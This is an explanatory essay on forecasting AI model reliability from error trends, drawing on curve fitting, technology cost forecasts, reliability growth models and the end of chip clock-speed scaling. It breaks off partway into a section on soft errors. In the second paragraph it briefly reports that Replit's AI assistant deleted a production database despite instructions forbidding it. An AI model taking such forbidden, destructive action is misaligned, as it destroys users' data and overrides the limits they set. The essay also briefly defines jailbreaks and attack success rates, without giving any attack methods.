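# Forecasting AI model reliability from error trends across generations

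## How an error trend becomes a forecast

Forecasting the reliability of AI models means estimating how often a future model will fail from the failure rates of earlier models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new language models every few months. They and outside testers score each model on fixed sets of questions, attacks or tasks, which produces a series of error rates for each product line. The simplest forecast extrapolates from this series by fitting a curve to the past error rates and reading off the next value. A hindcast tests the method by making a forecast from data up to some past date and comparing it with what followed.

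People deciding whether to let a future model work unsupervised need such a forecast most. A firm that designs a service now and launches it in eighteen months will run it on a model nobody has tested yet, and the design depends on whether a person has to check every output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper contrasts AI testing with older engineering fields such as aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

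Small error rates also compound over long jobs. An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps with software tools. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each of 100 independent steps finishes the job about 37% of the time, while one with a 0.1% chance per step finishes about 90% of the time. The two agents would look almost the same on an ordinary chart of test scores.

### What the error rates measure

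A factual test asks questions with known answers, and the model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain by declining to answer or admitting it doesn't know. The wrong-answer rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and abstains on 300, and its successor gets 800 right, 100 wrong and abstains on 100. The wrong-answer rate stays at 10%, but the hallucination rate doubles from 25% to 50%.

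A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its safety rules, for instance by adding a phrase to a harmful request or by encoding it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, and the judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words or another AI model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that two such rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities behind them are comparable and the tests measure those quantities validly. Comparing generations therefore requires the same kinds of harmful request, the same limits on the attacker, a judge that is equally accurate on both models and the same counting rule. On the same model, an attack that works 1% of the time scores 1% if the tester tries it once, but about 63% if the tester tries it 100 times and counts any success.

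For tasks such as writing software, the simplest measure of error is the share of attempts that fail. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead estimates a time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about four minutes.

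A generation is one step in a line of successive products, such as a developer's model and its successor. Where one generation ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgment. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists these release dates for OpenAI models: GPT-4 in March 2023, an update to it in November 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, o1-preview in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. With o1, OpenAI began training models explicitly to reason step by step. A forecaster can treat o1-preview as GPT-4o's successor or as the start of a new line, and can count the GPT-4 update or leave it out, and each choice gives a different curve.

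Tests also become less useful as models improve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language-model scores, starts with the GLUE test in 2018, then moves to SuperGLUE by 2019 and to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by 2020. On MMLU, OpenAI's error rate fell from about 56% with GPT-3 in 2020 to about 11% with GPT-4o in 2024, which leaves little room for later models to show progress. Other series have gaps. METR, for example, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. So a forecaster often has only a few data points from one unchanged test.

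### Four curves, and why nines help

Write $e_n$ for the error rate of generation $n$. A straight line,

$$e_n = a - bn,$$

takes the same number of percentage points off the error each time. It has to reach zero eventually and then go negative, which no error rate can do. An exponential decline,

$$e_n = A r^n, \qquad 0 < r < 1,$$

removes the same fraction each time and never quite reaches zero. Adding an error floor $c$ gives

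$$e_n = c + A r^n,$$

where only the part of the error above $c$ shrinks. The floor may come from the system, or from faults in the test such as wrong answers in its key.

The logistic S-curve usually describes success instead of error:

$$s(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}.$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the inflection point, after which progress slows. The error rate is $1 - s$, so a ceiling of 94% success means an error floor of 6%.

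Percentages are a poor scale near 0% and 100%. Success rates of 99% and 99.9% look alike, although one system fails ten times as often as the other. Engineers therefore count nines. A 99% success rate is two nines, 99.9% is three, and an error rate of $e$ corresponds to $-\log_{10} e$ nines. At high success rates, this number nearly equals the base-10 log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Zamalloa-Chion (2025) calculates in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* that the log-odds of 99.99% are about 4. Log-odds are zero at 50% and spread out rates near 0% as much as rates near 100%, so they suit an attack success rate that falls from 90% to 2%.

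Log-odds also turn a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k(t - t_0).$$

The forecast stays between 0 and 100% however far the forecaster extends that line. At low error rates, it is almost the same as a forecast of exponential decline, because $s/(1-s)$ is then close to $1/e_n$.

Some people think reliability improves in nines, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". If so, error falls exponentially with effort, but it falls exponentially with each generation only if developers put equal effort into each one. Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium, agrees about the effort but thinks that each nine requires a new way of working, and concludes that "extrapolation doesn't work".

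These views are less opposed than they sound, because separate inventions can add up to a smooth trend for as long as they keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this. The product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing fast, at a gradually declining rate, until the last curve passes its inflection point, and then it levels off. A forecaster looking only at the smooth part could not tell how many curves were left.

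### Three scores and their possible futures

Suppose the first three generations of a model get 24%, 12% and 8% of a test's questions wrong. The curves forecast the following error rates.

| Curve | 4th generation | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −1.3% | −9.3% | −17.3% |
| Exponential, fitted to the logarithms | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 4.1% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
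| Exponential to a 6% floor | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The best-fitting straight line drops 8 points per generation and falls below zero by the fourth. The exponential multiplies the error by about 0.58 each generation. The floor curve levels off at 6%. The scores are 18, 6 and 2 points above that floor, each gap a third of the one before, so the next gap is 0.67 points and the forecast is 6.7%. Someone who can tolerate 2% errors would wait until the sixth generation if the exponential is right, but if the floor is real, no generation would reach 2%.

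The floor curve passes exactly through all three scores, while the exponential misses by up to 1.2 points. The exact fit is not evidence for the floor, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through practically any three scores that fall and then start to level off.

Chance alone could also produce misses of that size. A test's questions are a sample of the ones the tester might have asked, and a score from $N$ independent questions has a standard error of

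$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{N}}.$$

An error rate of 5% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends ways to account for this noise when running and reporting language-model tests. On a 1,000-question test, the three scores in the example have standard errors of about 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9 points, and the exponential misses them by 1.1, 1.2 and 0.4 points.

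The floor itself turns out to be flimsy. Solving for it gives

$$c = \frac{e_1 e_3 - e_2^2}{e_1 + e_3 - 2e_2},$$

which is 6% for these scores. Now let the second score be 13% and the third 7%, each about one standard error away from the original. The formula gives −0.2%, and the floor has vanished. A fourth score would settle a good deal, since 4.4% and 6.7% are about three standard errors apart on a test of this size. By then, of course, the fourth generation is already out.

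Real tests are often noisier than the formula suggests, because their questions are not independent. METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian note that results within a family are correlated, so the suite provides less information than 228 unrelated tasks would.

High reliability makes the shortage of data worse. At 99.9% success, a tester expects one error in 1,000 questions. If the model answers all 1,000 correctly, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 questions with no errors.

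### Ceilings before the bend

Other series start at the opposite end, with models that fail nearly every task, and there an S-curve is the natural choice. The difficulty is the ceiling. The logistic curve is the solution of

$$y' = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)y,$$

and while $y$ is small compared with $L$ the bracket is close to 1. Growth is then roughly $y' = ky$, an equation with no ceiling in it. Early data can fix $k$ quite well and still leave $L$ almost free.

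Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, constructed an extreme case in which S-curves grow as pure exponentials up to half their ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide until the lowest one starts to bend, and no amount of perfect data from before that point can separate them. They also ran a milder test, using five noisy points from before the bend to estimate the ceiling of an ordinary logistic curve, which was actually 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was supplied. These averages look more accurate than they should because the calculation began by assuming a ceiling anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. As they point out, the uncertainty in a single trial is also far larger.

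Data from further along the curve reduce the uncertainty in the ceiling, but slowly. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured this effect with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, summarises the result as a 20% uncertainty in the ceiling, at 95% confidence, when the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%. That margin is very wide for reliability, because ceilings of 94% and 99% success differ by only about a twentieth but imply error floors of 6% and 1%.

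The mistakes also tend to be underestimates. Modis warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and compensates by running several fits with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that estimates of the inflection point tend to land near the date of the forecast. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

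That bias matters for a recent dispute about AI. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's 50% time horizons, using models released up to November 2025, and put the inflection point at June 2025. The S-curve fitted the past better than METR's exponential, though they caution that the two fits minimised different quantities and that data alone cannot rule out either. The low-ceiling bias would tend to produce an inflection point like this, a few months before the last observation, even if growth were still exponential. METR's chart, which Nguyen and Fithian reproduce with releases up to May 2026, still shows exponential growth.

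### What goes on the horizontal axis

The trend also depends on what the error is plotted against. The invented example used the generation number. Suppose the second model came out a year after the first, and the third only six months after that. The improvement slows down when measured by generation, because the error halves and then falls by a third. But it speeds up a little when measured by date, from a 50% fall per year to a pace of 56% per year, and the error no longer seems to be approaching a floor.

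The computing power used in training is closer to a cause of progress than the date is. But developers no longer publish it for most leading models, and it leaves out the computing a model does while it answers. Forecasters can also use a capability score, a single number for a model's general ability, and convert it into an expected result on a particular test. One such score is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers. Another is PC-1, the single number that best accounts for the differences between models' results on many tests.

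Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared these options in hindcasts on 38 models and six tests. When they used each model's actual value on the horizontal axis, the root-mean-square error was 6.8 points with PC-1, 8.0 with Elo, 10.2 with computing power and 14.6 with release date. A future model has no capability score yet, so a real forecast must predict that score too. For the leading models, predicting PC-1 from release date and then the test result from PC-1 gave an error of 8.2 points, and the same method with Elo gave 9.5. The error was 12.5 with release date alone and 11.9 with computing power alone. It was highest, at 19.7, when computing power was used to predict Elo and Elo to predict the test result.

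These hindcasts covered only a short way ahead, in some cases two months, and were based on few leading models. Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their central date was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

A miss of 8 points matters little when predicting whether a model will pass half a test or most of it. But when a model line's error rate is already down to 8%, missing by up to 8 points either way means the successor could be perfect or fail twice as often. Misses probably shrink near the top of a test, where the S-curve flattens, but they would have to shrink a lot before forecasts could distinguish a score of 99% from 99.9%.

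## Cost and failure curves in other technologies

Few language-model tests have run unchanged for more than a few years, so they provide little evidence of how accurate forecasts remain over many generations. Manufactured goods have far longer cost records, which researchers have used to make and score thousands of hindcasts. Costs and error rates are different measures, but both can fall by a roughly constant percentage, and in both cases a forecaster has to decide how far to trust a short, noisy, falling series.

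### Cost against output, and cost against time

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft production and proposed that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. This is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve:

$$C = C_1 Q^{-w}.$$

Here $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit and $Q$ is the number of units made so far. Each doubling of $Q$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. If a doubling makes the product 20% cheaper, then $2^{-w} = 0.8$ and $w = -\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$. A product that costs \$100 when output reaches 1,000 units will cost \$80 at 2,000 units, \$64 at 4,000, and about \$11 after ten doublings, at roughly a million units.

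Early studies tended to find learning rates near 20%, meaning that cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, think those examples were almost certainly a biased sample. In their own data, the learning rate is 23% for solar panels, 5% for wind turbines and 44% for transistors.

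The main rival to Wright's law leaves output out. The generalised Moore's law, which takes its name from Gordon Moore's forecast for the number of transistors on a chip, has cost changing exponentially with time:

$$C_t = C_0 e^{\mu t},$$

where $\mu$ is negative if the technology is improving.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A law based on annual output alone did worse over short periods. One that combined annual and cumulative output did worse over long periods, probably because it had an extra parameter to fit. A law that combined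 time and cumulative output fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

The best and worst of the remaining laws differed little. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger, so a forecaster would have gained much more from knowing which products had steady trends than from picking the right curve.

Wright's and Moore's laws perform alike because output usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative output grows as $e^{rt}$, Wright's law becomes

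$$C_t = C_0 e^{-wrt},$$

which is Moore's law with $\mu = -wr$. With a 20% learning rate and output that doubles every two years, the cost falls by 10.6% a year under either law.

Lafond and colleagues tested whether output fluctuates enough in practice to distinguish Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative output, from Moore's law, which predicts it from time. Across 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the output that manufacturers later achieved. Cumulative output smooths out good and bad years. They show that if output grows at rate $g$, the variance of growth in cumulative output is approximately $\tanh(g/2)$ times the variance of growth in annual output. At 10% growth that factor is one twentieth, so cumulative output grows at a nearly constant rate and is almost impossible to distinguish from a time trend.

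The two laws give different forecasts if production slows down or speeds up. Under Moore's law, costs keep falling at the same rate, while under Wright's law a country could make solar panels cheaper by building more of them. Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established that output causes costs to fall, and lower prices may also raise demand. Error trends in AI have the same ambiguity. If a model line's errors fall while its training budget and number of users both grow steadily, the date, the budget and the usage will all fit past errors about equally well. Their forecasts will differ only when the budget or usage starts growing at a different rate.

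### How fast the forecasts go wrong

A forecaster also needs to know how large the forecast error is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated the likely size of errors in forecasts based on Moore's law and checked the result against historical data. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy sources and household goods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many of the data series had only 15 or 20 annual values.

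Their model is a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. A shock in this model is permanent. If a shortage makes a product 10% dearer this year, every later forecast starts 10% higher. In an ordinary regression line a shock is temporary, and the forecast returns to the old line the next year. Nagy and colleagues used regression lines, and their forecast for solar electricity therefore began with a sudden drop, since recent prices had been above the long-run trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short range.

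To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they took the average change over the last $m$ years and added it $\tau$ times to the latest value. If the shocks are independent, the squared error of this forecast should average $K^2A$, with

$$A = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The first term comes from future shocks. There will be $\tau$ of them, each with variance $K^2$, and because they are independent, their variances add up to $\tau K^2$. This term remains even if the forecaster knows the true drift exactly.

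The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of $m$ noisy changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. A forecast $\tau$ years ahead adds this error $\tau$ times, which multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. With five past changes, $A$ is 1.2 one year ahead, mostly because of the new shock. At five years, the two terms are equal and $A$ is 10. At twenty years, $A$ is 100, and four fifths of it comes from the error in the drift.

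Farmer and Lafond tested this with windows of five yearly changes, which are very short but leave plenty of later data for scoring. They moved the window through every series and forecast every later year, producing 8,212 forecasts. The main analysis used the 6,391 forecasts made up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors grew with the horizon much as $A$ predicts, but they were about twice as large as the formula implied. Shocks tended to persist, so an unusually good year was often followed by another. They corrected for this with one extra number, the same for all technologies, chosen to match the size of the observed errors. The match in size is therefore not a separate test, although a single number could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons.

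Longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to the longest window in the main comparison, 16 changes. This is good evidence that rates of improvement are fairly stable, because older data would make forecasts worse if the rates kept changing. Beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to show this.

### Solar prices after the forecasts

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to past data on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% intervals. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, as expected from their wide intervals, which reflected a short and volatile record. As in the earlier tests, the forecasts used the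 amount of equipment that was later installed, so they show how accurate the method would have been for someone who already knew how fast the market would grow.

Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that model energy and the economy. On average, the projections had the cost of a solar power system falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and all were below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over a decade, 2.6% a year compounds to a 23% reduction, and 15% a year to about 80%. A published forecast from 2010 that used plain Wright's law came far closer to actual 2020 costs than any of the modellers' projections from that time.

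Many of those models set a floor, or minimum cost, for solar, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. Modellers had reasons for including floors, since a model without limits may project solar panels being installed faster than anyone could build them, but they had no evidence for the particular values. An error floor added to an AI model's trend because the curve looks as if it ought to flatten could fail in the same way.

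Solar is a favourable case because it is one of the fastest-improving energy technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies with costs in 2019. The ranges from Wright's and Moore's laws contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges, but both methods were too pessimistic. The middle forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an institute involved in the work. The six technologies are related and the period was at most ten years, so the pessimism may reflect one good decade for clean energy more than a general bias.

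### The same formula for model generations

Farmer and Lafond's formula can also show roughly how uncertain a forecast of model errors would be. Let $y$ be the logarithm of a model's error rate and let each step be a generation instead of a year. The forecaster has to estimate the spread $K$ from the same few changes, so the errors follow Student's t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. With five past changes, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for a normal curve. The error rate could therefore be higher or lower than the central forecast by a factor of

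$$\exp\left(2.78\,K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/5}\right).$$

| Spread $K$ | One generation ahead | Two generations ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 10 |

A spread of 0.5 means that a typical generation improves more or less than average by a factor of about 1.6. Suppose the latest model gets 8% of questions wrong and the error rate has fallen by an average of 40% per generation. The central forecast is 4.8% for the next model and 2.9% for the one after. With a spread of 0.5, the interval is about 1% to 22% for the next model and about 0.3% to 29% for the one after. Both intervals include 2%, so someone who needed an error rate below that would learn very little from this forecast.

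This is an illustration, and nobody has shown that the errors of successive models follow a random walk. A spread of 0.5 is within the range found in the cost data, where it is 0.15 for solar panels, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a spread of about 0.4 for a technology that improves by 40% per year and 0.55 for one that improves by 50%. A model generation may be longer or shorter than a year.

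A longer record would still leave much of the uncertainty. With sixteen past changes and the same spread, the factor for the next generation would be about 3, because most of the uncertainty comes from a shock that hasn't happened yet. The intervals may also be too narrow. If model errors had the same persistence as costs, and squared misses were twice as large as the simple formula implies, the factors of 4.6 and 10 would become roughly 9 and 27.

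The previous section's invented scores of 24%, 12% and 8% contain only two changes. The same calculation gives a margin of error for the fourth generation of a factor of about 24 in either direction, or an interval from 0.2% to more than 100%. Farmer and Lafond did not use windows of fewer than four changes, because the expected squared error is infinite below that number. A confident forecast from three models must therefore rely on information beyond their scores.

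Part of the scatter in test scores comes from the choice of questions, and this noise, unlike the shocks in the cost data, doesn't carry over from one model to its successor. Treating it as permanent would make the forecast intervals grow too fast. A fault in how a developer trains its models could well carry over to the next generation, and would behave more like a shock in the cost data.

### Finding and fixing faults

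Reliability engineers have their own version of the experience curve, and it deals with failures directly. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, studied several mechanical and electromechanical systems under development at General Electric and found that they became more reliable at remarkably similar rates. When Duane plotted the average time between failures against total test time, with both scales logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. If $N(T)$ is the number of failures in the first $T$ hours of testing, then

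$$\frac{N(T)}{T} = aT^{-\beta}.$$

This equation has the same form as Wright's law, with hours of testing in place of units produced. The left-hand side is the average failure rate over the whole test, including the early period when failures are more frequent. The current failure rate is that average multiplied by $1-\beta$.

The *Power law (Duane) model* page in NIST's engineering handbook gives typical values of $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.6. At $\beta = 0.4$, doubling the total test time cuts the failure rate by 24%, and a tenfold cut takes about 316 times as much testing. In Karpathy's account of self-driving cars, each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. On a Duane curve, each nine multiplies the total test time by the same factor, so it takes much more testing than the one before.

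The curve depends on engineers running the system until it fails, tracing the cause, changing the design and testing again. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and fixing them lowers the failure rate substantially. A fault that causes one failure in 10,000 hours may take 10,000 hours to appear, and removing it lowers the rate only slightly.

The Crow-AMSAA model turned Duane's line into a statistical model in the 1970s. The name comes from a researcher called Crow and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. In this model failures arrive at random, at an average rate of

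$$\lambda(T) = abT^{b-1}, \qquad b = 1 - \beta.$$

Failures become rarer as testing goes on if $b$ is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1. Treating failures as random lets engineers put confidence limits on the current failure rate and test whether the curve fits the data.

A panel of the US National Academies reviewed reliability growth models for the Department of Defense and listed their assumptions. The models assume that only the fixes change from one test to the next. If engineers test a machine in the cold, repair what breaks and then test it in the heat, its failure rate may go up even though the design has improved. Adding new functions can also raise the failure rate if the faults they introduce outweigh the repairs. The Crow-AMSAA curve also assumes that reliability grows smoothly during a test, although in practice it jumps when engineers install a fix.

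The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) accepted the use of reliability growth models for planning tests and, after checks on their assumptions, for tracking progress. The panel behind the report did not support using them for forecasts without thorough validation, and it expected validation to show regularly that they could not predict reliability "past the very near future". This is an expert judgment rather than a count of scored forecasts. The report does give results for weapons programmes. Of 170 systems since 1985, 30% had not demonstrated their required reliability, and 9 of 15 fell short in a separate 2011 review. These figures are only indirect evidence against the models, because a missed requirement may reflect an unrealistic target or a poor design.

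In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones, an engineer at NASA, analyzed 14 sets of failure times, nearly all from military handbooks. The failure rate fell in ten of them, and nine of those fitted a pattern in which the rate drops quickly at first and then levels off. Across the ten, the final rate averaged 17% of the initial one. In the other four sets, the rate rose to between two and five times its starting level. Some of those four may come from tests in which nobody was trying to fix the problems found.

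The longest series, which Crow had used as an example, has 56 failures. A Duane line fitted to the first five failures forecasts about 17 by time 365, which is too low by a factor of three, because the fiftieth had already happened by then. Jones also fitted the same five points with a curve whose failure rate eventually becomes constant. It forecasts about 73 failures by the same time, which is too high by nearly half. The failure rate did level off in this series, but five failures were too few to show at what level.

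Duane's curve also differs from a constant improvement per generation. Jaaskelainen (1982) showed that if the failure rate falls by the same ratio from each test to the next, the points on a Duane plot form a curve instead of a straight line. Assuming equal improvement per redesign and assuming a straight Duane line can both fit the same past data but give different forecasts for the next product.

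### Which products got into the data

The success of the cost forecasts depends partly on which technologies the researchers included. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 because they had no significant downward trend. Among them were crude oil, petrol, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost generally rose by a factor of two or three over the period studied. Excluding them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond judged each trend from the complete series. A forecaster partway through a series could not have known whether its trend would last. The hindcasts do include technologies whose trends changed speed, but this selection was more likely to exclude those whose early gains later disappeared.

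The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either. Researchers collected them from published studies, many of which set out to show an experience curve. Way and colleagues think that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, and that only a small group has improved exponentially at a steady rate.

Language models have improved on many tests, which is a reason to group them with technologies that improve over time. But a model line can improve on one kind of error and not another, and a forecaster who picks a test because its error rate has been falling introduces selection bias. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues identify selective data and overfitting as recurring faults in forecasts of energy technology, a field with far more data than AI reliability.

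It may be possible to predict which products will improve quickly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customised for each site. They matched the answers to the learning rates of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Nobody appears to have built a comparable method for predicting which kinds of AI error will fall fastest.

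Costs can also have floors, though not the kind that a faulty answer key creates for error rates. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-run downward trend, so cheaper power stations can lower the total only so far. Farmer and Lafond's case for this floor is much stronger than the case for the solar floors because it rests on a specific part of the cost that isn't falling. A claim that error rates have a floor needs the same kind of evidence, such as an audit of the test's answer key.

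No one responds to improvements in solar panels by trying to make them more expensive, but jailbreak tests measure success against people who look for new attacks once the old ones stop working. Duane's curve assumes that test conditions stay the same while engineers remove faults, and attackers deliberately change those conditions. A falling attack success rate on a fixed list of jailbreaks could therefore follow a Duane curve closely and still poorly predict how the next model will fare against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

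## Chips and airliners whose trends broke

The cost trends that Farmer and Lafond tested were steady enough for older data to improve the forecasts, but a steady trend can end within a generation or two. The best-known example is processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Intel's 486 ran at 33 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1990, and its Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz (billion) in November 2000, a rise of about 44% a year. Another ten years at that rate would have brought clock speeds to 57 gigahertz.

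In its joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry predicted that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 11.5 GHz in 2010, or about 24% a year. Intel was more optimistic, announcing in June 2001 that its experimental transistors would make processors of nearly 20 GHz possible by about 2007.

The Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. Its desktop processors were still below 4 GHz in 2010, although IBM sold a mainframe chip that ran at 5.2 GHz. The roadmap's 2010 figure was about three times too high for an ordinary processor, even though the forecasters had assumed growth at roughly half the historical rate. *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, a later study of radiation errors in chips, gives 3.5 GHz as the usual limit and about 5 GHz as the maximum. A few desktop chips have since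 briefly reached 6 GHz.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Clock speeds rose because transistors shrank. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor $\kappa$:

- The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, so it works as before.
- Its area falls by $\kappa^2$, so $\kappa^2$ times as many transistors fit on a chip.
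- Its capacitance $C$, the charge it stores per volt, falls by $\kappa$, and so does the current $I$ that it carries.
- The time it takes to switch is proportional to $CV/I$, which falls by $\kappa$. The clock frequency $f$ can therefore rise by $\kappa$.

The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to $CV^2f$, which changes by

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\cdot\kappa = \frac{1}{\kappa^2}.$$

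Each transistor uses $1/\kappa^2$ as much power and $\kappa^2$ times as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doesn't change. With $\kappa$ at about 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, ran 40% faster and was no harder to cool.

This worked only while engineers could keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage depends on the threshold voltage $V_t$ at which the transistor turns on:

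$$I_{\text{off}} \propto 10^{-V_t/S}.$$

$S$ depends on temperature, not size, and at room temperature it cannot fall below about 60 millivolts in an ordinary transistor. To keep transistors fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers had to lower the threshold too, and each cut of 60 to 100 millivolts multiplied the leakage by ten. By 2004 the insulation inside the transistors of Intel's newest chips had also thinned to about 1.2 nanometres, only a few atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it.

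Supply voltages therefore stopped falling at around one volt. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, the power per transistor no longer falls, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Holding the clock speed fixed as well reduces the increase to 40%. Chipmakers kept clock speeds roughly fixed, found other ways to save power, and used the extra transistors for more memory and several processor cores per chip. Apple's M1 chip of 2020 had 16 billion transistors, nearly 400 times as many as the first Pentium 4, and ran at 3.2 GHz.

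Transistor counts and clock speeds rose together for decades because both depended on shrinking transistors. A forecaster who extrapolated both trends in 2001 would have been roughly right about transistor counts but badly wrong about clock speeds.

Some people foresaw the problem. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage below the threshold voltage would not scale with the transistor's other properties. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that on current trends a chip would have the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and of a rocket nozzle by 2010. Intel's forecast of nearly 20 GHz came four months later and was based on the switching speed of single experimental transistors, which are easy to cool on their own.

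Clock speeds kept climbing until shortly before they levelled off, so the clock-speed data showed no early sign that the trend would break. The sign was in heat per square centimetre, which was rising towards a limit that engineers could estimate from the physics of cooling. Gelsinger's extrapolation didn't come true either, because designers changed their approach before chips got that hot.

### The soft errors expected by 2011

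A soft error is a bit flipped by radiation in a chip that is otherwise undamaged. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons, and a neutron that hits a chip can release enough charge to change a stored 0 into a 1. Engineers had studied soft errors in memory since the early 1980s. Logic circuits, which do the calculating, were much less vulnerable.

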